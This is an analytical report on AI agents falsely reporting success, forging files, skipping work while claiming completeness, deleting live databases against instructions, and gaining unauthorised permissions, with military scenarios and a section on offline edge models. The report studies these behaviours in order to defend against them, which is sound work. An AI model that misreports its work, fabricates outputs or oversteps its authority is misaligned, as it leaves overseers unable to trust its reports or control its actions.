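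The logs sometimes show that an agent had information that it had failed before it made a false report. In tests by Guo and colleagues, one agent searched for the dose of a blood thinner, recorded "Dose found: None" and then gave a specific dose. The log doesn't show whether it gave the number in order to mislead. The evidence of intent would be stronger if an agent reported honestly when told that someone would read its log and falsely when told that nobody would. Whoever has to fix the agent needs to know whether it meant to mislead, though the officer waiting for the engineers does not.

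### How often failures come back as successes

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' reports with the final state of the system in two sets of tests. The first, tau2-bench, is a successor to the airline test that the Princeton group used. Agents from eight model families served simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company, and software checked whether the final records were correct. The agents failed 1,730 of 9,876 runs. Advani sorted these failures by the wording of the agent's last message, and a manual check of 200 agreed with the sorting in 91.5% of cases. Agents claimed success in 36% of the failures, admitted failure in 44%, and were unclear in the rest.

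Agents claimed success in 45% of failures at the airline and 47% at the shop, but in only 3% at the telephone company. The simulated telephone customer can inspect the phone and see whether the repair worked, while in the other two settings only the agent can change the records. This difference is encouraging for anyone who wants to add an independent check. But the 3% comes from 15 cases in one line of business, and phone repairs differ from refunds in other ways too, so Advani does not treat it as proof.

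Models differed almost as much. GPT-5.2 reported success in 13% of failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. The Qwen model reasons in writing before it answers, but in these runs it produced arguments that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

In the second set, AppWorld, agents write code to operate simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. They finish by entering "success" or "fail" in a database, so nobody has to interpret their wording. The agent entered "success" in 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs (75.8%). False claims were more common on the easiest tasks (88%) than on the hardest (70%). A typical agent read many records, changed nothing and reported that it had finished.

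The 75.8% figure is probably too high for today's agents. It comes from older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and Advani had to leave out 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without entering anything. If all of those runs had counted as failures without a claim of success, the share would have been 29%. Advani also excluded two agent designs because they enter "success" every time they finish, whatever the result. Including them would have raised the share.

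### What a "done" report is worth

An officer who sees only the reports needs to know how many of the "done" reports are false. If a is the share of tasks the agent completes and f is the share of its failures that it reports as done, the false share is

(1 − a)f / (a + (1 − a)f)

If an agent completes 90 of 100 tasks and reports 76% of its failures as done, the officer receives about 98 "done" reports, of which seven or eight (about 8%) are false. The officer hears of only two or three failures, so the agent's success rate appears to be almost 98% instead of 90%.

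A headquarters could gain more from an agent that admits failure than from one that rarely fails. Under the formula, if the agent failed ten times less often but reported its failures the same way, 0.8% of its "done" reports would be false. If it still failed 10% of the time but reported only 3% of those failures as done, the false share would be 0.3%.

For Advani's customer-service runs, the formula gives a false share of about 11% for the airline, 12% for the shop and 0.4% for the telephone company, assuming agents reported every completed task as done.

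### Broken tools and unread files

Guo and colleagues measured what agents do when they cannot complete a task. They wrote 200 tasks that involved reading or downloading files, then disabled a tool or withheld the file. They tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier, and the table gives averages across them.

| Obstacle | Agent hid the problem | Agent forged the missing file |
|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool is broken | 63% | – |
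| The file lacks the information needed | 76% | – |
| The file is unreadable, and one with a similar name lies beside it | 54% | – |
| The download tool is missing | 72% | 22% |
| The file does not exist online | 61% | 45% |

In the third row, the agents answered from the wrong file without disclosing the switch. The last column counts agents that wrote a file themselves and saved it under the requested name without indicating that it was artificial. A staff officer who checked the folder would find a document where the agent had reported it.

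Guo and colleagues used only tasks that were impossible as worded, so their results show how agents behave once stuck, not how often they get stuck. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave agents work they could have finished. They asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs, and to explain how they had scoped the review. Every collection fitted within the models' input limits, and nothing was broken.

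The researchers then searched the logs for files the agent had never opened. They call it overclaiming when an agent reports work that its log shows it did not do. Their standard for opening a file was lenient, as a single line was enough.

In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 53% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete. In 27% it did not mention the unopened files, and in 20% it disclosed that the review was incomplete. If the reviews that did not mention the unopened files are also counted as misleading, the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for the smallest GPT-5.6 model. Of all the reviews that came without a warning, 63% were incomplete.

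The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that read every file missed 32% of the defects, while agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58%. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed 77%, but their readers at least knew the review was unfinished.

Smyth and colleagues used large collections with scattered evidence because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. Their rates therefore describe long, tedious reviews, not agent work in general. Reading forty overnight reports for an intelligence section is a review of this kind.

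### What the developers report

Anthropic tests for this failure before it releases a model. In one evaluation, the model receives the log of a coding session with hidden failures, such as failed tests, and has to summarise the work. Claude Fable 5 wrote a dishonest summary 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6, according to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed Anthropic's June report.

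Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, published in September, reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it has completed a task. It also reports that the model is less honest under pressure and more often follows instructions to assert something false when the harm seems low.

Smyth and colleagues also tested Fable 5, and it misled the reader in 75% of its incomplete reviews. The difference in tasks probably explains the gap between 4.6% and 75%. In Anthropic's test, the failures are recorded in the text that the model has to summarise. An unopened file leaves no such record, so the model would have to compare its log with the list of files to notice the omission. A headquarters that relied on the lower figure would expect honest reports about failed actions but could still receive false ones about skipped work. OpenAI and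 Anthropic have released newer models since these tests, and their rates may be lower.

### Where false reports come from

Training may reward a model for appearing to finish a task. Developers often give a model one score for a whole attempt, based on the result or the final message. If the grader cannot see the work, a model that read 31 of 40 files may score higher by reporting that it read all 40 than by reporting the true number. Kalai and colleagues found the same flaw in tests of factual knowledge, where a guess scores higher than "I don't know".

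Smyth and colleagues also suggest a different explanation, that training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported. Saying they had finished would then have earned the same reward as finishing, and the difference would have appeared only when users assigned longer and duller work. The researchers tested neither explanation.

Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI blamed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions on graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. The company then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. GPT-5 had been trained against deception, and in Guo and colleagues' tests it never hid that a file did not exist online. Yet it hid a missing download tool 72% of the time and a broken reading tool 62% of the time. The later GPT-5.6 models misled the reader in 94% of their incomplete reviews.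 Training can evidently remove the behaviour in one situation but leave it in others that look much the same to a person.

Tools also contribute to false reports. Guo and colleagues point out that an error usually reaches the model as one more line of text, with no instruction to stop. Some tools return no error at all. A mail server's "queued" notice means only that the server has accepted a message, so it isn't enough evidence for an agent to report the message as delivered.

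Models hide problems more often when they must answer in a fixed format, such as multiple choice. When Guo and colleagues dropped that requirement, the rate at which three models hid a problem fell from 88% to 48% for the first, from 95% to 73% for the second and from 88% to 53% for the third. Military staffs depend on fixed formats, and a status table with columns for the unit, the message and the time sent has no place to record that the message was not sent. A column headed "Not done, because" would be easy to add, although nobody seems to have tested whether it would help.

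False reports can also pass up a chain of agents. Smyth and colleagues ran 1,200 more reviews in which they required or forbade six models to delegate work to subordinate agents. Delegation led to more complete reviews, but when a delegated review was incomplete, the final report omitted this in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. The Claude models failed to disclose gaps more often when they delegated than when they worked alone. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". In a headquarters, a supply agent could falsely report that its task was done, and a coordinating agent could then report that all preparations were complete.

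### Units that certified training they had no time to do

Armies received false reports long before they used language-model agents. *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), by Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras, two retired officers at the US Army War College, drew on interviews with officers and Pentagon staff. It concluded that the Army required more of its units than they could do, and that officers routinely certified that they had met these impossible requirements. An earlier War College study had found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. Higher headquarters still expected every unit to report full compliance.

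One officer said that squads had their smartest soldier take an online course nine times, once for each member, so that everyone had a certificate. Another had changed a soldier's distance from a bomb blast in an injury report because the true distance would have forced the unit to evacuate a leader it needed. Officers seldom called this lying and spoke instead of checking the box or giving headquarters what it wanted.

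Wong and Gerras published no rate, so nobody can say whether officers certify undone work more or less often than agents do. In both cases, though, the superior asks for more than the subordinate can deliver, provides a form on which the expected answer is yes, and sees the form but not the work. Agents have no careers to protect, but if graders have rewarded reports that looked complete, training has given them a similar incentive.

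An experienced commander knows roughly which human reports to doubt. The officers whom Wong and Gerras interviewed cut corners mainly on requirements they considered pointless or harmful. A signaller has little reason to invent a message to the engineers, because he loses nothing by admitting that the radio failed, and other people's lives may depend on the message. This experience is a poor guide to reports from agents, which in Advani's tests made false claims most often on the easiest tasks, where a commander would be least inclined to check.

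In that respect agents add a new problem, and they also speed up the old one. A soldier needed an afternoon to take one course nine times, while an agent could fill in certificates for a whole battalion in seconds, with plausible dates and scores. If staffs hand agents the reports that nobody has time to write truthfully, higher headquarters will receive more reports that are better written but no more truthful.

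An agent's reports are easier to check than an officer's, because the software around the agent can record every tool call and an inspector can compare the report with what the agent did. No such log exists for checking a company's report about the 41 days it did not have.

### A warning, a no-strike entry and a load of fuel

A false report that an action was done is more harmful than no report, because it stops people from trying again. In the minefield example, 2nd Brigade is due to cross at noon while the mines on the western approach are still live. Suppose the staff notices in time and tells an agent to warn the brigade. The message fails to send, but the agent reports that it was sent. Without that report, the operations officer would have radioed the brigade. Instead, the officer crosses the warning off the list and takes 2nd Brigade's silence to mean it has understood.

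The more units that need the same warning, the more likely it is that at least one has not received it. If each "sent" report has an 8% chance of being false and the errors are independent, that probability is 57% for ten units.

A failed update to the no-strike list can go unnoticed for months. For example, an analyst learns that a clinic has opened in a former warehouse and tells an agent to protect it. The form lacks a required field, so the database saves the entry as a draft, but the agent reports that the clinic is on the list and the analyst stops worrying about it. When targeting staff later search the list, they find nothing at those coordinates and take this as permission to proceed. The 2019 note about the school at Minab never reached the target database either, and a false report of success would make such an omission harder to catch because people would have no reason to look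 for it.

In supply work, the record itself may become false. Suppose an agent has to move 40,000 litres of fuel, enough to fill about 20 Abrams tanks, to a forward depot. It updates the stock ledger and reports the move as done, but its request for lorries has failed. A planning agent reads the ledger, which matches the report, and sends a battalion forward. Nobody discovers the error until the tanks reach the depot, when the fuel is still hours behind them.

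Agents in civilian use have already misreported serious events. In 2025, an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database and misreported what had happened. No public account describes a military operation that went wrong because an agent falsely reported success. Investigators might easily miss such a case, since it would look afterwards like an ordinary failure of communications or supply.

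### Checking the system instead of the report

The most direct remedy is to ignore the agent's account and check what it was supposed to change. Before the agent starts, someone writes a condition that will be true only if the task succeeds. When the agent stops, a separate program tests the condition and marks the task as done or not done. This program needs permission to read the relevant system, but the agent should not be able to alter the test or its result.

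The fuel example shows why the choice of condition matters. A check can confirm that a record changed when nothing else did.

| Agent's report | Weak check | Stronger check |
|---|---|---|
| "I warned 2nd Brigade about the mines" | The messaging tool accepted the message | 2nd Brigade repeats back the location and the time |
| "The clinic is on the no-strike list" | The database saved an entry | A search from the targeting staff's own account finds the clinic |
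| "The fuel is at the forward depot" | The ledger shows 40,000 litres | The depot measures its tanks and signs for the delivery |

Soldiers and pilots already make the first of these checks by repeating important radio messages back to the sender, and software should not be allowed to replace this old habit. The stronger checks are harder to carry out. A unit that must keep radio silence cannot acknowledge a warning, and a depot needs people to measure its tanks. When a warning cannot be acknowledged, the software should show "sent, not confirmed" and let the officer decide whether to send a runner. A check also covers only what its author thought of. If the agent sends 2nd Brigade the wrong grid reference, the brigade will repeat the wrong reference back, so someone still has to compare it with the map.

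Asking another language model to review the agent's work is an unreliable way to catch false reports of success. Advani gave five models the logs of customer-service runs and asked whether the agent had completed its task. The best model scored 64% at separating false successes from real ones, where guessing would score 50%. Telling the models exactly what the agent should have done didn't help. On AppWorld, the best model scored 54% at separating false successes from failures where the agent didn't claim success.

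The judges tended to mistake confident wording for evidence of success, so they rated agents that admitted failure as more suspect than agents that failed and claimed success. A staff that relied on them would spend its time investigating the honest agents. Advani's judges were mostly models from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do better, but any judge that reads only the log will miss a failure the log doesn't record.

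Advani did better with a much simpler program, a classifier trained on the words and phrases that tend to accompany false successes. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, while the best language-model judge caught 13%. Half of the flags were false alarms. The classifier also lost much of its accuracy when Advani moved it from the airline to the shop, so a headquarters would have to collect its own examples, perhaps 50 to 100 of each kind. Officers won't have time to open every log, but they could use the flags to decide which to open first.

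Instructions help to a degree. When Guo and colleagues told agents not to guess and to report anything unusual, the rate at which three models hid a problem fell from 64–83% to 25–50%. Xu and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity while it works. When the probe detected a high risk of a false report, the software made the agent review its log before continuing. This cut false reports by 41% on average in three small open models. The method requires access to a model's internals, which users of commercial models normally don't have.

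Skipped reading needs a different check, because opening a file does not change it. The log does record which files an agent opened, and Smyth and colleagues measured skipped reading without relying on a model's judgement. Software could do the same for every intelligence summary and print the result at the top, for example "31 of 40 reports opened", with a list of the other nine. The count would not measure how well the agent understood what it read. In Smyth and colleagues' tests, though, agents reported a planted defect 83% of the time when they had read all the lines that revealed it, and 2% when they had not.

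## Small models on disconnected equipment

Many of the checks that catch a false report need a network. While the link is down, a depot can't sign for a fuel delivery and 2nd Brigade can't repeat a warning back. If the agent runs in a data centre, the unit loses the agent too. Armed forces therefore want edge models, which are small enough to run on equipment in the field without a link. These models generally know less than the largest ones, and a unit depends on them most when the link is down and many of the checks that would catch their mistakes are unavailable.

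### Why units lose the link

According to CSIS's *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security*, both sides in Ukraine jam radio and satellite links, often cutting front-line units off from their headquarters. FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025), in *EdgeRunner 20B*, add that an enemy can destroy a data centre, and that security rules keep classified data off public networks even in peacetime.

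Distance and scarce bandwidth cause problems even without enemy interference. The US Indo-Pacific Command's second-largest data centre is 9,000 miles from its headquarters in Hawaii, according to Defense One's *How a former Marine is rewriting the future of battlefield AI* (2026). In Breaking Defense's *Navy, Marines race for better at-sea connectivity using clouds* (2023), a rear admiral said that he loved the cloud but did not always have access to it at sea.

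A unit may also switch off a working link because transmitting reveals its position. Russian command posts in Ukraine gave away their positions this way. If an agent's tools run on a laptop and its model runs in a data centre, a task that calls the model 15 times needs at least 15 transmissions.

### Fitting a model onto a laptop

A model's parameters have to sit in fast memory while it runs. Developers commonly store each one as a 16-bit number, and there are eight bits in a byte. For a model with 20 billion parameters, the weights alone need:

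- at 16 bits, 20 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 40 gigabytes
- at 4 bits, 20 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 10 gigabytes

A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory can hold only the 4-bit version. Storing each parameter in fewer bits is called quantisation. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so software rounds each parameter to the nearest one. If the values run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a parameter of 0.137 becomes 0.1. Developers can also train a model with fewer parameters from the start, or use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one's output.

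An agent needs memory for its model's weights and for the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every token the model has read. For Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, the cache for a 128,000-token input takes up about 17 gigabytes at 16 bits, four times as much as the weights at 4 bits.

Power and heat limit how fast a model can run. FitzGerald and colleagues measured the speed of gpt-oss-20b, an openly available OpenAI model, on three machines. They assumed that a typical agent task requires reading about 628,000 tokens and writing 22,000. Dividing these token counts by the measured speeds gives a rough time per task.

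| Machine | Tokens read per second | Tokens written per second | Time for one agent task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop graphics card (RTX 5090) | 10,944 | 262 | 2 minutes |
| MacBook Pro M4 Max | 1,659 | 95 | 10 minutes |
| MacBook Air M3 | 365 | 23 | 45 minutes |

Software that caches text the model has already processed would shorten these times, while long inputs and an overheating laptop would lengthen them. The graphics card can draw 575 watts, which comes to about 28 kilowatt-hours over two days of constant use. A vehicle's generator can supply that much energy, but a soldier can't carry enough batteries to do so. SIGNAL Media reports that the Marine Corps is interested in an intermediate option, powerful servers the size of carry-on luggage.

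### What shrinking a model costs

Small models store fewer facts. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, gpt-oss-20b answered 6.7% correctly and 91.4% incorrectly, so it declined only about 2%. The larger gpt-oss-120b answered 16.8% correctly and 78.2% incorrectly. Yet gpt-oss-20b declined 56% of the questions in *KGHaluBench* (2026), another knowledge test, so a staff can't use one test to predict how often the model will guess on another.

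*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that recall of scholarly references rises with a model's size and with how often the topic appears in its training text. On rare topics, small models make up formulaic references. Distillation may not help, since the smaller model still has less room for facts. Loading manuals, maps and orders onto the laptop does help, because the model can look things up, but it makes the inputs longer.

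4-bit models can do badly on long inputs. In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) hid facts in long texts and asked models to find them. At 8 bits, performance fell by less than 1% on average across all the study's tasks. At 4 bits, average losses on the search tasks reached 23% with inputs of 128,000 tokens. With one common 4-bit method, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59% on a multilingual version of the task, while the similarly sized Qwen 2.5 72B lost nothing. Losses tended to be larger outside English, which is a problem for a unit reading intercepts in other languages. The models tested date from 2024.

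In the same study, 4-bit models also scored slightly lower when writing factual biographies, mostly because they declined to answer more often. Declining more often could be an improvement for an intelligence section.

Running a model at lower numerical precision can damage its tool use with little change in its final score. Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, ran openly available models on tau2-bench at 16, 8 and 4 bits. On the telephone-company tasks, the success rate of Gemma-4-31B fell only from 66.7% at 16 bits to 65.4% at 4. But the share of its tool calls that requested a tool not on its list rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The benchmark allows ten failed calls per run, so the agent could usually recover. When the researchers counted only successes with at most two failed calls, the gap between the 16-bit and 4-bit versions grew from 1.3 to 16.7 points.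 Retries take a lot of time on a laptop that needs 45 minutes for a task.

The 4-bit version made the same kinds of mistake as the original, but more often. Performance fell significantly in only two of the ten combinations of model and task, and 8-bit versions performed nearly as well as the originals. Prompting the agent to diagnose each error and correct the call eliminated the drop where it had occurred.

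Other tests show that the effects of quantization vary with the prompt and the model. Hu (2026), in *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, compared how well 8-bit and 4-bit versions of two small models recovered when a tool temporarily failed. For one model, the result ranged from a 50-point advantage for the 4-bit version to a 35-point advantage for the 8-bit version, depending on the prompt. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested three models on tool use in Polish and advises never running them below 3 bits for agent work, though each model failed in a different way. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that 4-bit versions of coding agents can match the originals' accuracy but differ in how they use tools and how they fail.

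Careful engineering can recover much of the loss. In the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), some early attempts did significant damage, but a version that kept the last ten layers at 8 bits showed only marginal harm. Compressing the KV cache requires the same care. *SAW-INT4* (2026) found that the simplest 4-bit compression of the cache reduced an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's scores to nearly zero, while a better method came within a point of the original. A buyer therefore learns little from the label "4-bit" and has to test the exact version that troops will carry.

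Size alone doesn't predict an agent's reliability. In the full benchmark from which Roig drew his logs, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 58.5%, about the same as DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion and scored 59.4%. V3's further-trained successor, V3.1, scored 92.2%. In Jang and colleagues' telephone tests, a 4-bit Qwen model with 9 billion parameters completed 95% of tasks, far more than a Gemma model with 31 billion.

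### The claim of parity with GPT-5

EdgeRunner AI sells language models for laptops and other field equipment. FitzGerald and colleagues, who work for the company, trained gpt-oss-20b further on 1.6 million records drawn from military documents and websites, then compressed it to 4 bits. They report that the result, EdgeRunner 20B, matches or exceeds GPT-5 on most military tests.

Both models answered four sets of questions at three levels of reasoning effort. Another language model graded the replies against reference answers.

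| Reasoning effort | Combat arms (180 questions) | Combat medic (446) | Cyber (142) | General military (5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Tie | Tie | Tie | GPT-5 better |
| Medium | Tie | Tie | Tie | EdgeRunner better |
| High | EdgeRunner better | GPT-5 better | Tie | EdgeRunner better |

A tie means only that the test found no statistically significant difference between the models. On the cyber questions at medium effort, EdgeRunner made 39% more errors than GPT-5, but with only 142 questions, the difference could be due to chance. The clearest warning comes from the medical set, where EdgeRunner made about 69% more errors than GPT-5 with both models at high effort.

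The paper gives errors only relative to GPT-5's, so a reader can't tell whether the models get 5% of answers wrong or 50%. The test sets are secret, although US service members and civil servants can ask to audit them. The company's software helped produce three of the four sets, using a process similar to the one that produced the training data. Officers vetted those questions and the researchers removed overlaps, but the method probably still favours the model trained on that data. On the cyber set, which an expert wrote without AI, EdgeRunner never beat GPT-5.

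The results suggest that a model on a soldier's laptop can answer many questions about doctrine about as well as a leading cloud model from August 2025. They don't extend to agents, because neither model used tools or carried out a task with several steps. EdgeRunner didn't launch WarClaw, an agent system that runs entirely on the device, until April 2026 (James, 2026, *EdgeRunner Launches WarClaw Agentic AI & Decision Support*).

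### Forty-eight hours alone

Suppose an infantry company runs a planning agent on a laptop, using a 20-billion-parameter model. While its network link works, the laptop refreshes its maps and databases every few minutes, sends hard questions to a larger model at division, and passes requests for mortar fire to the battalion for checking. Jamming cuts the link at 18:00 on Monday.

The company loses current data first. Engineers close a bridge at 19:30, and at 22:00 the agent sends an ambulance towards it because the laptop's copy of the map still shows it open. If the route were labelled "last updated Monday 18:00", the driver would at least know that it might be out of date. An agent may also make up the missing information. According to Defense One's *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running* (2026), Anthropic gave this as one of its arguments against using its models in battle.

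On Tuesday morning, the commander asks for a plan to withdraw three platoons along two tracks, with one platoon always covering the others. Division's larger model would normally answer, but the company has lost its connection to it. The smaller model on the company's laptop produces a timetable in the usual format that puts two platoons on the same narrow track at 04:00. The laptop had every fact it needed, so fresh data would not have prevented the mistake. Nothing in the output shows that the problem was too hard for the model. Software could refuse the kinds of task that the smaller model failed in trials, which is safer than relying on the model's own confidence.

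That night, the agent swaps two digits of a grid reference in a request for mortar fire. An officer at battalion compares every such request with the observer's report and would have caught the error. The company has the report too, but the only person who could check the request against it has been awake for 40 hours.

A courier with a memory stick could bring newer maps without breaking radio silence, but the laptop still couldn't run a better planner and the officer would still be tired. For the mortars, ordinary software on the laptop could compare the two grid references and block the request if they differ.

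When the link returns at 18:00 on Wednesday, the laptop still holds messages it could not send. They include Monday's request for fuel, which a neighbouring company has since supplied, and a report placing 1st Platoon on a hill it left on Tuesday. If the laptop sends them all, the battalion may dispatch a lorry unnecessarily and mark 1st Platoon on the hill again. Each message therefore needs an expiry time, and the battalion's map should order positions by when someone observed them, not by when the report arrived.

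The laptop should fetch new orders, friendly positions and the no-strike list before it sends anything. Even then, the agent's own plans can mislead it. Its plan from Tuesday treats the bridge as open, but on Monday the engineers reported that it was closed. An agent that simply trusts the latest document will follow its own plan and send the next ambulance to the closed bridge.

### The case for a small model with a narrow job

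A small model with a few fixed tasks may be easier to trust than a large general-purpose one. A model stored on a laptop stays the same until someone replaces it, whereas a cloud supplier can change its model overnight. Before issuing the small model, a staff can test that exact version thousands of times without paying for each query.

Roig's logs support this argument. The 32-billion-parameter model succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts at each of two simple file tasks. It answered a database question correctly in only 13 of 30 attempts, often failing because it guessed how the tables were organised. It succeeded in all 30 attempts at an easier version with an instruction to look up the structure first. It also failed all 30 attempts at one spreadsheet task because it tried to work out an average by reading the figures instead of running a program. A headquarters would quickly find that weakness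 in testing and give the task to something else. Because the samples are small, even 30 successes in 30 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 88%.

Keeping the model's job narrow is difficult because a company cut off from its battalion has more reason to ask the laptop about everything, and a chat window accepts any question. Defense One reports that Bala Selvam, the technical chief of Special Operations Command Pacific, wants commanders to state in advance which tasks humans will do and which agents will do. Fixed forms would enforce that division better than a chat window. They would also reduce the variation in prompts that reversed Hu's results. But the more exactly a staff can define a task, the more likely a conventional program can do it, which leaves the model mainly with text such as a patrol's notes or a medical manual.

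Military medicine shows how hard it is to define "good enough". Slides from MHSRS, the US military's health research symposium, describe a chatbot that runs on a laptop without a network, is restricted to chosen sources, and helps users treat casualties. Its intended users want a "90% solution". That could mean advice for nine out of ten common injuries, in which case a medic can learn which ones are missing. It could also mean that one answer in ten is wrong, and a medic who can't reach a doctor has no easy way to know which.

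### What the field trials have shown

Selvam's command is working with Amazon's cloud business on small computing clusters for battalions, to replace larger ones that serve whole divisions. The partners first assumed that links would work up to the point of conflict and that most of the AI would run in Amazon's cloud, but they later concluded that smaller models could run in the field. Their public account gives no error rates, and Amazon has a commercial interest in the project.

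The Marine Corps plans to evaluate software from the company Ditto that connects radios, phones and drones in a local network when they can't reach the cloud. Marine documents describe tests with "degraded or denied" communications, but Defense One found few details on whether anyone had cut the cloud connection. iHLS reports that the contractor GDIT and Google tried portable AI systems in a US Air Force exercise. EdgeRunner says it has research agreements with the Army's and Air Force's laboratories.

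These projects show that the equipment exists and that forces want it. No public trial appears to report how often an edge agent failed with its link cut, or to compare it with a cloud agent on the same staff work. A brigade could measure both in one exercise. It would cut one company's link without warning, change ten facts while that company was disconnected, and give the same problems to a second company that stayed connected. Observers should keep counting errors for several hours after the link returns, when old messages and new orders reach the laptop together.

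## What civilian agent failures predict for military use

Until armed forces run such trials and publish the results, most evidence about how agents fail will come from civilian work. Applying that evidence to a headquarters requires an argument with three premises:

1. Agents fail in certain recognisable ways in civilian work.
2. Armed forces use the same models, with similar tools around them.
3. Military conditions are no more forgiving than civilian ones.

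If all three are true, a headquarters should expect similar failures, though the evidence that it will see the same kinds of failure is much stronger than the evidence that it will see them at the same rates.

### Six civilian failures

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit that writes programs from plain-language requests. The project was under a freeze, so nobody was supposed to change the live system. The agent deleted the live database anyway, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). It then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, which was wrong, and he recovered it himself. When he questioned the agent, it said it had panicked after its queries came back empty. That explanation is poor evidence of the cause because the model generated it after the event.

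In April 2026, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the live database and all the backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), which is also the source for the misinterpretation. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent made a single request to the cloud provider, whose system wiped the backups along with the database. The outage lasted 30 hours. The cause is less certain than the deletion itself, because the OECD labels its summary AI-generated and much of the public account comes from the company's founder.

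The consultancy Deloitte used an OpenAI model while preparing a 237-page report on welfare for the Australian government. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment and references to academic papers that do not exist. Deloitte's report also credited a real law professor with a book she never wrote, and correspondence from the employment department, DEWR, shows that the citation gave a publisher, a year and page numbers. Deloitte refunded part of the fee and said the corrections did not affect its findings. In November, Fortune (2025) reported fabricated research in another Deloitte report, for a government in Canada.

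Invented references have also appeared in court cases. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, usually citations to nonexistent cases. The database listed 2,184 decisions on 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal-data company.

The last two cases come from METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which collects 44 episodes in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that some agents fabricated results and others gained permissions nobody had given them. In 25 of the 44 episodes, the agent both overstepped its task and hid something. None of the agents disabled a monitor or erased its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have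 caught all 44 episodes.

In security tests disclosed in 2026, models whose instructions described a simulation acted on real outside systems. Anthropic attributed its own models' behaviour to biased reasoning about the evidence and reckless pursuit of the task.

| Case | Type of failure | What it might look like in a headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Acting beyond its authority, then a hallucination about recovery | An agent edits the target database during a freeze and reports that nobody can restore the old version |
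| PocketOS | Misread instruction | An agent told to clear old map overlays deletes the current ones and their backups |
| Deloitte | Hallucination | An estimate quotes an intercept that does not exist |
| Court filings | Hallucination | A legal review of a target cites an invented rule |
| METR: fabricated results | False success | An agent reports the outcome of a war game it never ran |
| METR: extra permissions | Acting beyond its authority | An agent uses another officer's account to open a report |

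The table includes no cases of agents using outdated data. Such cases probably seldom reach an incident list, because an agent that copies an old record appears to have done its job, and people tend to blame whoever kept the record.

Larger collections of incidents support the premise that agents fail in recognisable ways. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorted 695 incidents from two public repositories into types of breakdown between agents and the people who use or encounter them. All 23 cases checked afterwards fitted an existing type, but with so few cases, up to about 12% of incidents could still belong to types the study missed.

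### What incident lists leave out

Incident lists do not count the tasks that went well, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. The raw numbers in the court database, for example, can be misleading. The database held about 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and three times as many ten months later. By Vaquill's count, American entries involving a lawyer rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025.

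Most of the database's 15-fold growth in a year probably comes from more people using the tools and more judges looking for errors, rather than from worse models. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. Early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5. GPT-5.1 did somewhat worse than those early GPT-4o models, hallucinating 6.57% of its citations.

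The database also contains little information about which models fail. In 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, the tool is implied or unidentified. Charlotin warns that he tracks only the fake citations that a court discusses.

Striking failures, such as when an agent deleted the emails of Meta's alignment director, are more likely to become public, while subtler ones stay inside the organisations that discover them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), from Australia's industry department, argues that companies keep most failures private to protect their reputations.

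METR's collection of 44 incidents is also selective. METR found more than 100 successful cheating attempts in its own tests and included only the 18 incidents it thought most interesting. Another 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models, which reflects how much Anthropic publishes and does not show that its models behave worse than others. METR also cannot rule out that companies missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

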